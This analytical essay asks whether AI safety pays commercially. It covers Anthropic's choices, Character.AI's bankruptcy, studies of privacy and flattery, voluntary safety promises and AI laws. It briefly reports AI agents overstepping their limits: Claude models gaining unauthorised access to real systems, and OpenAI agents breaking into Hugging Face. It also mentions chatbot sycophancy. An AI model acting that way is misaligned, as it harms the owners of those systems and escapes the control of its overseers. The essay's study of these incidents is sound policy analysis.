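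The cynics' theory explains the publicity around Mythos well, but it explains Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon contract less well. A company that cared only about appearances could have accepted the contract and published a statement of principles. The theory also doesn't explain the 30-day rule, which annoyed the banks and law firms that Anthropic most wanted to impress. In both cases the company seems to have put safety ahead of its commercial interests. Its warnings can be sincere and still sell the product, and their sincerity makes no difference to its revenue.

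Critics in the safety movement make nearly the opposite complaint, that the company's commitment was real and has weakened. Former employees and others familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. On the day of the listing, over 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September over safety, was among them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

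That is an opinion, and Nolan's sources may have left with grievances. But the critics have some support in Anthropic's own documents. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan, that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it, and that the company will slow frontier development only together with the rest of the industry. The race models would predict this of a developer that wants both to be careful and to survive. Anthropic said on its website that in July it had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It deserves credit for reporting them, but customers who pay extra for a safe supplier might fairly ask what they are getting for the money.

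If customers are paying for a reputation for safety, a company under pressure can save money by cutting the safety work that customers cannot see. If the critics are right, protection of customers' data should therefore stay strong while research on controlling future systems shrinks as a share of spending. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing that share every year.

### Why one company cannot settle the question

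Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done without its safety programme. It might have released Mythos in April, kept the Pentagon as a customer and earned more, or it might have failed to recruit the people who made Claude good at programming and earned much less.

Selection bias is also a problem, since people discuss Anthropic because it succeeded. Suppose 20 companies started with a safety-first plan and 200 without one, and every company had a 5 percent chance of becoming a giant. We would expect one safety-first giant and ten others. The safety-first giant might credit its success to safety, although its plan had made no difference. To learn whether the plan helps, researchers would need to count the safety-first companies that failed, and few people write about those.

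Even if we knew exactly whether safety investment had paid off for Anthropic, the answer might not apply to other firms. The first company to make safety its brand can attract customers and researchers who want a careful developer, but there may not be enough of them for a second or third. Anthropic's revenue also doesn't measure how safe its models are, let alone whether they are as safe as society needs.

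The 30-day rule offers a better test because it affected only some customers. Companies with zero-retention contracts had to accept the rule or avoid the new models, while other business customers faced no change. Anthropic could compare how much each group spent before 9 June, during the summer and after the rule ended in September. Any slower growth among the zero-retention customers would be an estimate of what the safeguard cost. The export order would matter less than it seems, since it took the models away from both groups at once. The main weakness is that banks and hospitals may adopt new models more slowly than other companies anyway. Anthropic could check this by comparing how the two groups responded to earlier releases.

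## Consumer chatbots, users' choices and the cost of harm

Anthropic prospered with a reputation for safety. If safety pays, a developer whose product harms people should also suffer commercially. The best-documented case is Character.AI, an app in which people chat with AI characters. Families sued the company over teenagers' suicides and self-harm, and it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Bankruptcy requires a company to disclose its finances, which makes it possible to estimate how much the harm contributed to the failure.

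### The rise and fall of Character.AI

Investors put $150 million into Character.AI in 2023 and valued it at $1 billion, according to Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. In 2024 the founders and several researchers left for Google DeepMind, and Google licensed the company's technology. By October 2025 the app had about 20 million monthly users, about a tenth of them under 18, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

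Some users treated the characters as friends, therapists or romantic partners. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the chatbots. His family and others sued. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company settled several of these suits in 2026. The settlements ended those cases without a ruling on whether the chatbots caused the harm.

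On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited these chats, at first to two hours a day and then to less, and it introduced a system for checking ages (Fortune (2025)). A year later its chief executive, Colin Adams, told the bankruptcy court in a sworn declaration that the app had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, notes that the declaration does not date these figures.

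If both counts are right, the app lost about 8 million users, four times the number of minors it said it had. The ban can explain most of that loss only if many teenagers had registered as adults and the age checks caught them. Adults also had reasons to leave, since the company had started showing advertisements in mid-2025 and had switched from building its own models to adapting cheaper ones.

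The company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would shut the app down if nobody offered to run it. Disney agreed at the start to pay $20 million to license some of the technology. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by a New York investment firm, opened the bidding for the app at $10 million. It won the auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. If the court approves them, the two sales would bring in about $52 million, or 5 percent of the 2023 valuation.

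Attorneys general from 42 states had tried to block the sale because the data included children's private conversations. By their count, minors held 2.1 million of the app's 21 million American accounts. The final terms exclude all accounts of users under 18.

### How much of the failure came from the harm

The table gives the company's main monthly costs and revenues in millions of dollars. The figures come from Adams's declaration, as reported in Rijo and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

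| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 13.8 | 10 | 7.0 (January to August) |
| Subscriptions | 0.6 (January) | | 2.8 (August) |
| Advertising | none | 0.5 (July) | 2.5 (August) |

In 2026 the company spent more a month on computing power than the $5.3 million it earned in its best month. Salaries and benefits added about $2.5 million a month. Even without legal bills or any other costs, the company would have lost more than $4 million a month.

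Its actual operating loss in August was $8 million to $9 million. After computing and staff, that leaves about $4 million to $5 million a month for everything else, including lawyers, marketing and offices. The running cost of the lawsuits cannot have been higher than that, although one-off settlements may have been extra. This supports the account in the filings, as paraphrased by Koebler, that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but the business was unsustainable even without them.

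Customers did not punish the company. Its monthly subscription revenue rose more than fourfold between January 2024 and August 2026, a period that included the lawsuits, the settlements and most of the bad publicity. Other companion apps grew too. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that such apps earned $150 million on phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the first quarter of 2023. Most adult users probably did not think they were in danger themselves, and customers seldom pay to protect other people.

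Investors may have reacted more strongly. Many AI companies lose money and depend on continued financing. According to Rijo, lawsuits and regulators scared investors away from Character.AI. *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026) reports that none of 28 potential buyers wanted the whole company. If fear of liability cut off new funding, the harm could have been decisive even though the legal bills were modest.

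But investors had other reasons to stay away. The founders had left, computing cost more each month than the app earned, and shortly before the bankruptcy Disney hired the previous chief executive and about 65 technical staff. Bot Mutiny reports that many employees had already quit because they doubted the company would last. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", but the managers of a failed company have an obvious reason to put legal and regulatory causes first. The harm probably hastened the bankruptcy, but the cost of running the chatbots made it likely anyway.

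The ban on minors may even have saved money. With 12 million users, the company earned about 44 cents a month from each one and spent about 58 cents on computing. If the 2 million minors were typical, losing them cost about $0.9 million a month in revenue and saved about $1.2 million in computing. The estimate is rough because some of the computing was for training, which does not shrink when users leave. It also doesn't show what a similar ban would cost a profitable developer, because this company was losing money on its average user.

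### OpenAI and Grok

Lawsuits can also follow harm to people who never used the product. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July. OpenAI's ordinary customers lost nothing, so they had little direct reason to leave, though some may wonder whether the same agents are safe on their own systems. The suit could take years to reach a judgment or settlement.

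A $500 million court judgment would equal nearly eight years of Character.AI's revenue at its best monthly rate, but less than three days of revenue for a company earning what Anthropic did in the third quarter. For a company of that size, a court order restricting how it tests or sells its agents would probably matter more than the money.

A scandal over the chatbot Grok seems to have done little harm to the business of its developer, Elon Musk's xAI (later SpaceXAI). In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. Within a week the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Officials had probably chosen the company before the posts, but they did not cancel the contract.

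Nearly a year later, Grok still had paying users. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants and weighted the answers to represent all such users. About 20 percent had used Grok in the past month, but only 1.8 percent relied on it as their main assistant. Among Grok's users, 18 percent paid for a personal plan, compared with 12 percent of Gemini's and 25 percent of ChatGPT's. Without a comparable earlier survey, nobody can tell how many users the scandal drove away. Grok may have been on course for a much larger share, or its appeal to people who want a chatbot with fewer limits may have offset any losses.

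### What users say they would pay for privacy

Zou also ran a choice experiment on features that protect the user. Each respondent chose six times between two hypothetical plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price and in whether people reviewed conversations, whether the developer trained its models on them, and whether answers included sponsored content.

The analysis estimates a score for each plan from people's choices, much as the reward model does for answers in training on human feedback. A feature's value is its effect on the score divided by the effect of one dollar. For example, if each extra dollar lowers a plan's score by 0.04 and human review lowers it by 0.448, then adding review is equivalent to raising the price by 0.448 / 0.04, or $11.20. The scores are invented, but $11.20 is the figure Zou found.

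| Feature | Average value per month | For the least sensitive tasks | For the most sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | about the same | about the same |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

These figures are large, since $11.20 is more than half the price of a $20 subscription, but they are hypothetical. More than 80 percent of the respondents said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. If only that 18 percent would really pay $11.20, a developer would collect an average of about $2 a month per user. The estimate also leaves out every choice in which a respondent refused both plans, so it applies only to people who had already decided to take one.

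Users' ignorance of data policies explains some of the gap between concern and action. About 60 percent of respondents did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. The survey listed five ways for users to protect themselves, such as deleting their history. Respondents who knew the training policy used 0.34 more of them on average, twice the difference associated with an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. People who know such policies may be more careful in general, so teaching the policy to everyone else might have a smaller effect.

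Users put the highest value on removing the review of their conversations, which can serve safety. Reviewers can notice that a teenager is in danger or that somebody is planning a crime. Business customers had objected to Anthropic's 30-day storage rule over similar privacy concerns. A developer that follows its customers' wishes here will protect their privacy better but may leave other people less safe.

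A reputation for trustworthiness also brings in fewer users than one might expect. Among the 592 respondents who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59 percent put Claude higher. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent of all respondents, and Claude for 7 percent. Claude was in the top three for trustworthiness for 76 percent of its users, but for only 41 percent of people who had heard of it and did not use it. Using Claude may lead people to trust it, or people who already trust it may be more likely to try it, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

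### Paying for protection with real money

Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, tested privacy choices with small amounts of real money. Their 610 participants chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised one worth 35 (50 coins were worth a dollar), which required them to hand over personal data. If the data leaked, a pricing algorithm would charge them 30 coins more in a later purchase.

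Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 percent. Their expected loss was 0.3 × 30, or 9 coins, so the personalised basket was still the better deal, worth 26 coins on average. Others knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 percent. A neutral group faced the same possible loss from a random lottery rather than a leak.

When people knew the odds, about half chose personalisation whether or not a leak was possible. When the odds were unclear, 56 percent of the neutral group chose it, compared with 42 percent of those who risked leaking their preferences and 34 percent of those who risked leaking their sex, age and income. A developer with a good record therefore has a commercial reason to publish its leak rate, if customers believe the figure. A developer with a bad record gains less from publishing, but it also loses users if it keeps the rate secret.

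Participants could then bid for a label that would remove the risk in a second round. Bids averaged close to 15 coins (30 cents), the most the label could be worth in money. Those who had chosen personalisation bid 17.7 coins on average. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people overpay for certainty and that verified labels need not put a provider at a disadvantage.

That conclusion is less certain than the result on adoption. Participants could bid anything from 0 to 30 coins, so people who bid at random or chose the middle of the range would also have averaged 15. The neutral group, who had no privacy at stake, bid about as much as the others. Bids made after participants learned the outcome are better evidence that people care about leaks. Participants whose data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 coins, while those who had merely lost the lottery did not. However, 3 coins are worth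 6 cents, and the label in the experiment was perfect, unlike any real label.

Concern about privacy may matter even less when people hand whole tasks to an AI agent. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about 45 such tasks. After controlling for other factors, they found that trust in the agent and the prospect of saving money were linked to willingness to delegate, but privacy concern was not.

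### Whether users want more flattery

Users may enjoy a flattering chatbot even when it harms them, so one might expect competition to make chatbots increasingly flattering. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with 1,510 American adults and 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Each participant faced ten of the decisions and first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions after talking for a few minutes to an ordinary chatbot, some after talking to one instructed to flatter more, and the rest without talking to a chatbot.

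On average, 62 percent of the considerations that even the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's initial leaning. The chatbot still supplied enough new information to bring people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, which most of the 249 researchers who made forecasts had not expected. The more flattering version weakened this effect but did not leave people further apart than they would have been with no chatbot.

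Participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, in a choice that took effect for a random 1 percent of them, but this difference was only marginally significant. Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models flattered users about as much as the ordinary chatbot did, and newer models did not flatter more than older ones.

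The experiment is good evidence that customers do not reward developers for adding flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann did not offer a version that flattered less than the ordinary one, so we cannot tell from it whether customers would reward less flattery. Current models may already flatter exactly as much as users like, and that amount still biases the advice. The decisions in the experiment were also quite unlike conversations on a companion app. People who spend two hours a day with a character may want warmth and agreement that they would find useless in advice about a portfolio.

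### Which harms reach a developer's accounts

Developers lose money fastest from harms that customers notice during ordinary use, because someone who finds a chatbot less useful can switch to another the same day. Leaks take longer to have an effect, because most customers learn of them from the news, if at all, but the doubt then affects even people whose data never leaked. Serious injury to a user took far longer at Character.AI, where more than a year passed between the first lawsuit and the settlements, and subscription revenue kept growing in the meantime. Whether harm to people who don't use the chatbot costs the developer money depends almost entirely on courts and regulators.

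Whether the amounts are large enough depends on the cost of preventing the harm. Suppose a developer could avoid an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face by testing its agents for another month, at a cost of $1 billion in delayed revenue. If the intrusion would lead to a $500 million judgment one time in five, the expected saving is $100 million, and the developer releases the agents on time. The judgment would have to be $5 billion for the delay to pay for itself. A small company could not pay a judgment that size. The families with claims against Character.AI, for example, would have to share whatever the auction raised with the company's other creditors.

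Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats before it settled the suits, so the threat of lawsuits and new rules changed its product before any payment did. The change cost the company little, because minors were a tenth of its users and probably cost more than they brought in. A frontier developer that had to hold back its most profitable agents would have much more to lose, and so a stronger reason to fight the case.

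## Voluntary promises and safety laws for AI developers

Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats before any court ordered it to, but the change cost the company little. Promises that would take a lot of money or time to keep are a better test of whether a developer will fund safety without a mandate. Frontier developers have made several such promises since 2023.

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

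In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new research team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years. The team was to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Less than a year later its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI closed the team. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Arbel puts the share the team received at 1 to 2 percent.

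OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had "to date", meaning in July 2023, and it kept buying chips afterwards. If it had 100 units then and 1,000 two years later, it owed the team 20 units, or 2 percent of the later total. Arbel does not specify which total the 1 to 2 percent refers to, so OpenAI may have fallen short by less than that figure suggests. But Leike's complaint and the early closure of the team make it very unlikely that OpenAI kept its promise.

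The promise was expensive to keep, because OpenAI could use the same chips to train or run products that it could sell at once.

Figures for other developers are scarce. Gan assumes in a model that each developer devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety. Anthropic's accounts do not list safety spending separately.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. Under this policy, it added stricter filters and security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

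Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. According to the commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the new version replaced the commitment to pause with a roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and outside review in some cases, and turned some safeguards into recommendations to the whole industry. According to the newsletter Memorandum, a "dual condition" remains, under which Anthropic would consider a pause only if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. A developer in second place would therefore never have to pause, however dangerous its models were. Because models have different strengths, a company could often argue that it was in second place.

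Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". This is partly right. In Gan's race model, a developer that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of the safety gain that a common rule would bring. That still benefits the public, but the developer bears most of the commercial cost.

Critics noted that Anthropic had raised $30 billion in the same month, at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing doesn't prove that investors asked for the change. But a promise to pause puts more future revenue at risk as a company grows, so we should expect companies to weaken such promises just as their models become more powerful.

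In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). But it would pause only if its rivals verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Its October prospectus takes the same position, although Mowshowitz reads it to mean that Anthropic will host outside evaluators whatever its rivals do.

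### Pledges to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made promises at the White House that included testing their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for risks such as help with biological weapons or hacking. The pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (Fortune, 2023). Eight more companies joined that September (White House, 2023). The administration also said it would seek legislation (AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), but Congress passed no general law on AI safety.

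Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each promise. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 percent. The companies scored worst on protecting their model weights, the files that a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores measure openness at least as much as safety, because a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores the same as one that leaves them unprotected.

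At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds above which the company considered a risk intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By late 2025, 20 companies had signed, and METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for a company whose rivals were ahead.

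Publishing a framework takes a small team a few months, but refusing to release a profitable model could cost billions. No company has publicly and permanently abandoned a leading model because of these promises. Anthropic came closest when it restricted Mythos Preview, but about two months later it sold a filtered version to everybody.

### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It set out a three-step plan to slow AI development (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both welcomed it. Policymakers had mixed reactions (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*).

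Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf also observed that Anthropic was winning the race. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would benefit the leader most, so Amodei's proposal was in his company's interest as well as the public's. That doesn't make it a bad proposal, and rivals who were behind also supported it, although they gave up nothing by doing so because it did not bind them.

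The most favourable interpretation is that, as Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests, public statements help each firm expect the others to slow down too, provided the firms can check on one another. Whether firms slow down also depends heavily on how great they think the danger is. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, which is about 1 to 3 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly over ten years. In the earlier numerical example, firms race whenever the risk is below 2.5 percent a year, so even a chief executive who shared Amodei's fears might race.

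### The White House accord

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned
- an internal team that checks that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

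The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord fills one page, and President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord has no penalties, sets no limit on speed and does not require companies to publish the audits. It leaves open turning the four layers into law later. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

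An independent auditor and a board committee improve on the 2023 pledges because they give somebody outside management the job of finding faults. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor might have made those warnings harder to ignore. But an auditor has little power over a company that disagrees with it if the company chooses and pays the auditor and the findings stay private.

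Federal testing before release is voluntary too. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if their developers agree (Newsday). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the White House cut the period to 30 after industry pushback (PPC Land). The government then kept its testing rules private. Critics warned that this could give some developers a head start (Nolan, 2026). Only the largest companies have seen the test, so smaller ones cannot prepare for it.

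### What the laws require

Legislators have gone further in California, New York and the European Union. The table gives the main duties and their status in December 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same developers | Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations |
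| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model | Similar | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if larger |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

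The European law also requires providers of less powerful models to document them for downstream firms and to publish a summary of their training data. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on sale in August 2025 into compliance. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet the law's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

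SB 53 makes the promises in a company's own framework legally enforceable, but the company writes the framework and can change it if it explains why. The law makes it riskier to break a promise, and therefore riskier to make a strict one, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to promise less. Anthropic weakened its policy less than two months after the law took effect. Rivals' behaviour is enough to explain that change, and there is no evidence that the law caused it, but other states copying SB 53 should watch for developers promising less in response.

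Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a transparency law in Illinois. Amodei has since argued that transparency is no longer enough, and that the government should require technical tests of frontier models, much as aviation regulators do for aircraft. In November he set out principles for such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A careful developer may want a law to bind itself to its own promises, or simply to make rivals bear costs that it already pays.

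### What the laws cost

Reliable estimates of the cost to frontier developers are hard to find. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the AI Act, estimated in 2021 that the act would cost the European economy 31 billion euros over five years. But that estimate was for a draft that mainly concerned high-risk uses such as hiring software, before the EU added the duties for general-purpose models.

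A rough calculation suggests that the paperwork is cheap for the largest companies. Hiring 50 people at 500,000 dollars a year each to comply with all three laws would cost a developer 25 million dollars a year, about 0.04 percent of Anthropic's annualized operating expenses of 70 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The American fines are also small, since a million dollars was less than eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in that quarter. Europe's are more serious, since a fine of 3 percent of revenue would be 1.5 billion dollars for a company with 50 billion in annual revenue.

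A rule that delays releases would cost far more. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue, which was about 5.7 billion dollars a month in the third quarter, by a tenth. A 30-day wait would then cost about 570 million dollars, more than twenty times the annual cost of the compliance team, and a 90-day wait about 1.7 billion. The loss would be smaller if the government tested the model while the company ran its own tests. The difference in cost helps explain why developers accept transparency laws fairly easily, whereas the draft 90-day review met strong resistance.

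Nobody has yet measured how these laws affect developers' profits or innovation. California's has been in force for less than a year and New York's has not taken effect. The laws also bind only a few companies, and other changes in the industry make the effects on them hard to isolate. Downstream firms will provide better evidence because there are thousands of them.

### Whether investors value clear rules

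In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) looked for evidence in share prices. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025, sorted their topics into categories of risk, and measured how much of each day's news concerned each category. Shen then estimated how each American share tended to move when news in a category was unexpectedly heavy. If investors care about that kind of news, shares that are sensitive to it should earn different returns from other shares.

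Only one category, labelled misinformation, had a reliable effect. Shares that rose most with news in this category earned about 0.5 percent a month more than shares that rose least, or roughly 6 percent a year, after adjusting for other known sources of return. The result held in all 30 versions of the main test.

Shen found that the largest spikes in this category came from news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen therefore interprets heavy news coverage as a sign that policy is becoming clearer. On this reading, some firms do well when the rules become clearer and badly when the rules are uncertain, and investors demand a higher return for holding those firms' shares.

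Investors pay less for a share today when they require a higher return. If they expect it to be worth 110 dollars in a year, they will pay about 102 dollars for it at a required return of 8 percent, but only about 96 at 14 percent. By raising the return investors require, policy uncertainty would make it more expensive for these firms to raise money, and clear rules could help them. This resembles Porter's argument that regulation makes the return on a cleaner process more certain.

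But the evidence for this is indirect. Shen interpreted the category as being about policy only after seeing which news produced the spikes, and the effect also appears before ChatGPT, when there was much less AI policy to report. The measure doesn't separate news about strict rules from news about lax ones, so a firm might welcome clarity about a law that costs it money, and clarity could also come from a government's promise not to regulate. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private throughout the period.

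We also cannot tell from this study whether investors reward a company for making its models safer. The study's classification has a category for failures of AI systems themselves, but the news did not provide a usable measure of them.

### Writers who apply Porter to AI

Some writers argue that the Porter hypothesis shows AI regulation will help the companies it covers. Chatterjee (2023), in *Let’s not forget Porter’s Hypothesis when regulating AI*, says Porter described an inverted U, in which regulation harms innovation in an industry's early years and helps it later. That pattern is actually a U, and Porter did not claim it. Porter and van der Linde thought that a country could gain by adopting strict rules before others did.

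Chatterjee's own research on dyes is better evidence. In 1994 Germany banned certain dyes, which affected Indian leather and textile firms that exported there. Indian dye makers then spent more on innovation, but the leather and textile firms spent less. This supports the weak version of the hypothesis for the dye makers but not for the firms that the ban hit directly, and it doesn't show whether either group gained. If AI followed the same pattern, a law binding downstream firms could lead model providers to innovate. Chatterjee also concedes that data protection and drug regulation may have reduced or redirected innovation.

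*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) makes a bolder case, but the studies it cites do not support it. As we saw, Cohen and Tubb's meta-analysis of 103 publications was about how environmental rules affect productivity and competitiveness, and it most often found no significant effect. Abiri cites it as 58 studies confirming that such rules consistently drive innovation. Abiri also presents a survey about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, as early evidence from AI regulation. In it, 57 percent of institutional investors said clear rules would do most to help that market grow.

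Other examples show that good administration can make rules less burdensome. Britain's financial regulator lets selected firms test new products under supervision in a "sandbox", and firms that entered it raised 15 percent more funding. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after companies began paying fees that fund reviewers. Both results are useful to anyone designing an AI regulator, but they compare one way of regulating with another, so they cannot show that firms are better off regulated than unregulated. The drug review times also exclude the years of trials that the law requires beforehand.

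Abiri also cites IBM, which reported that new standards for tracking the origin of data cut the time needed to approve outside data by 58 percent. IBM adopted the standards voluntarily, so the example supports only the claim that voluntary investment can pay, if we trust a company's account of its own project. Tesla, another of Abiri's successes, did benefit from California's rules on electric cars, but part of its gain came at the expense of other carmakers, which bought credits from Tesla when they fell short.

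Abiri is more convincing on China. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, which weakens the argument American opponents of regulation often make that Chinese developers would overtake a regulated American industry. Baidu waited about six months for its chatbot's security assessment. But the rules include content reviews, so they don't show that Chinese developers spend more on preventing disasters.

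### The case against mandates

Abiri also summarizes the arguments against regulation. Google argued in 2025 that policymakers had paid too much attention to risks and too little to the cost of misguided rules. OpenAI warned that developers would move to places with weaker rules. Opponents add that compliance diverts money and staff from research, and that a review of several months can make a model obsolete before its release.

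The cost of compliance is a weak objection for frontier developers, though a good one for small downstream firms. Developers would also gain little by moving abroad, because the European rules apply to any model offered in the European market, wherever its developer is based.

The argument about delay is much stronger. Models improve so fast that a few months can decide which company customers choose, and a law cannot slow a developer that does not sell in the places the law covers. Abiri replies that leads do not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. If Abiri is right, a short delay may be enough to lose a lead, but developers also gain less from leading than they think, so a lead is not worth much risk.

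Another objection is that nobody yet knows what to require. Scores on safety tests tend to rise with general ability, as Arbel noted, so a law based on them could reward developers for building more capable models. This is a good reason for the law to begin with incident reports and outside testing, and to let the regulator change the tests, but not a reason to wait for a perfect measure.

### Rewards instead of penalties

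Arbel proposes rewards, partly because American politicians are unlikely to pass strict mandates. The main one is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the 1983 law that encouraged companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. The government could also favour safe developers when it buys AI, and award a presidential medal for safety research. Developers could patent the safety techniques they discovered, as long as they licensed them to everyone at a modest price.

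The licensing idea addresses a real problem, since rivals can now use a published safety method free. The tax credit could more easily waste public money. Suppose a developer already spends 100 million dollars a year on safety, and a 20 percent credit leads it to spend 110 million. The government pays 22 million for 10 million of extra work. A credit only on spending above the previous year's level would cost the government 2 million, but it would give companies a strong reason to relabel ordinary product work as safety. They could easily do so honestly, since some work, such as training on human feedback, has served both purposes. Relabelling is simple enough that companies might do it even if Arbel is right that they would not bother with elaborate schemes to misuse a modest subsidy.

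The evidence for prizes is weaker than it looks. Arbel cites an estimate that a federal quality award returned 820 dollars for every dollar spent, but the agency that runs the award commissioned the estimate. Arbel also cites the low injury rates in the federal voluntary safety programme, which admits only workplaces that already have below-average rates.

Government purchasing can also work against safety. In 2026, the Pentagon used its buying power to press Anthropic for fewer restrictions. A preference for safety in procurement would therefore depend on officials wanting the same kind of safety as the public, and on the next administration keeping the preference.

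Rewards don't slow development. Arbel counts this as an advantage, but it is also the main limitation of rewards if the danger comes mostly from the race. In Gan's model, developers responded to a higher safety share by racing faster. A tax credit could pay for research that a future safety law would need, but developers would still have the same reason to hurry.
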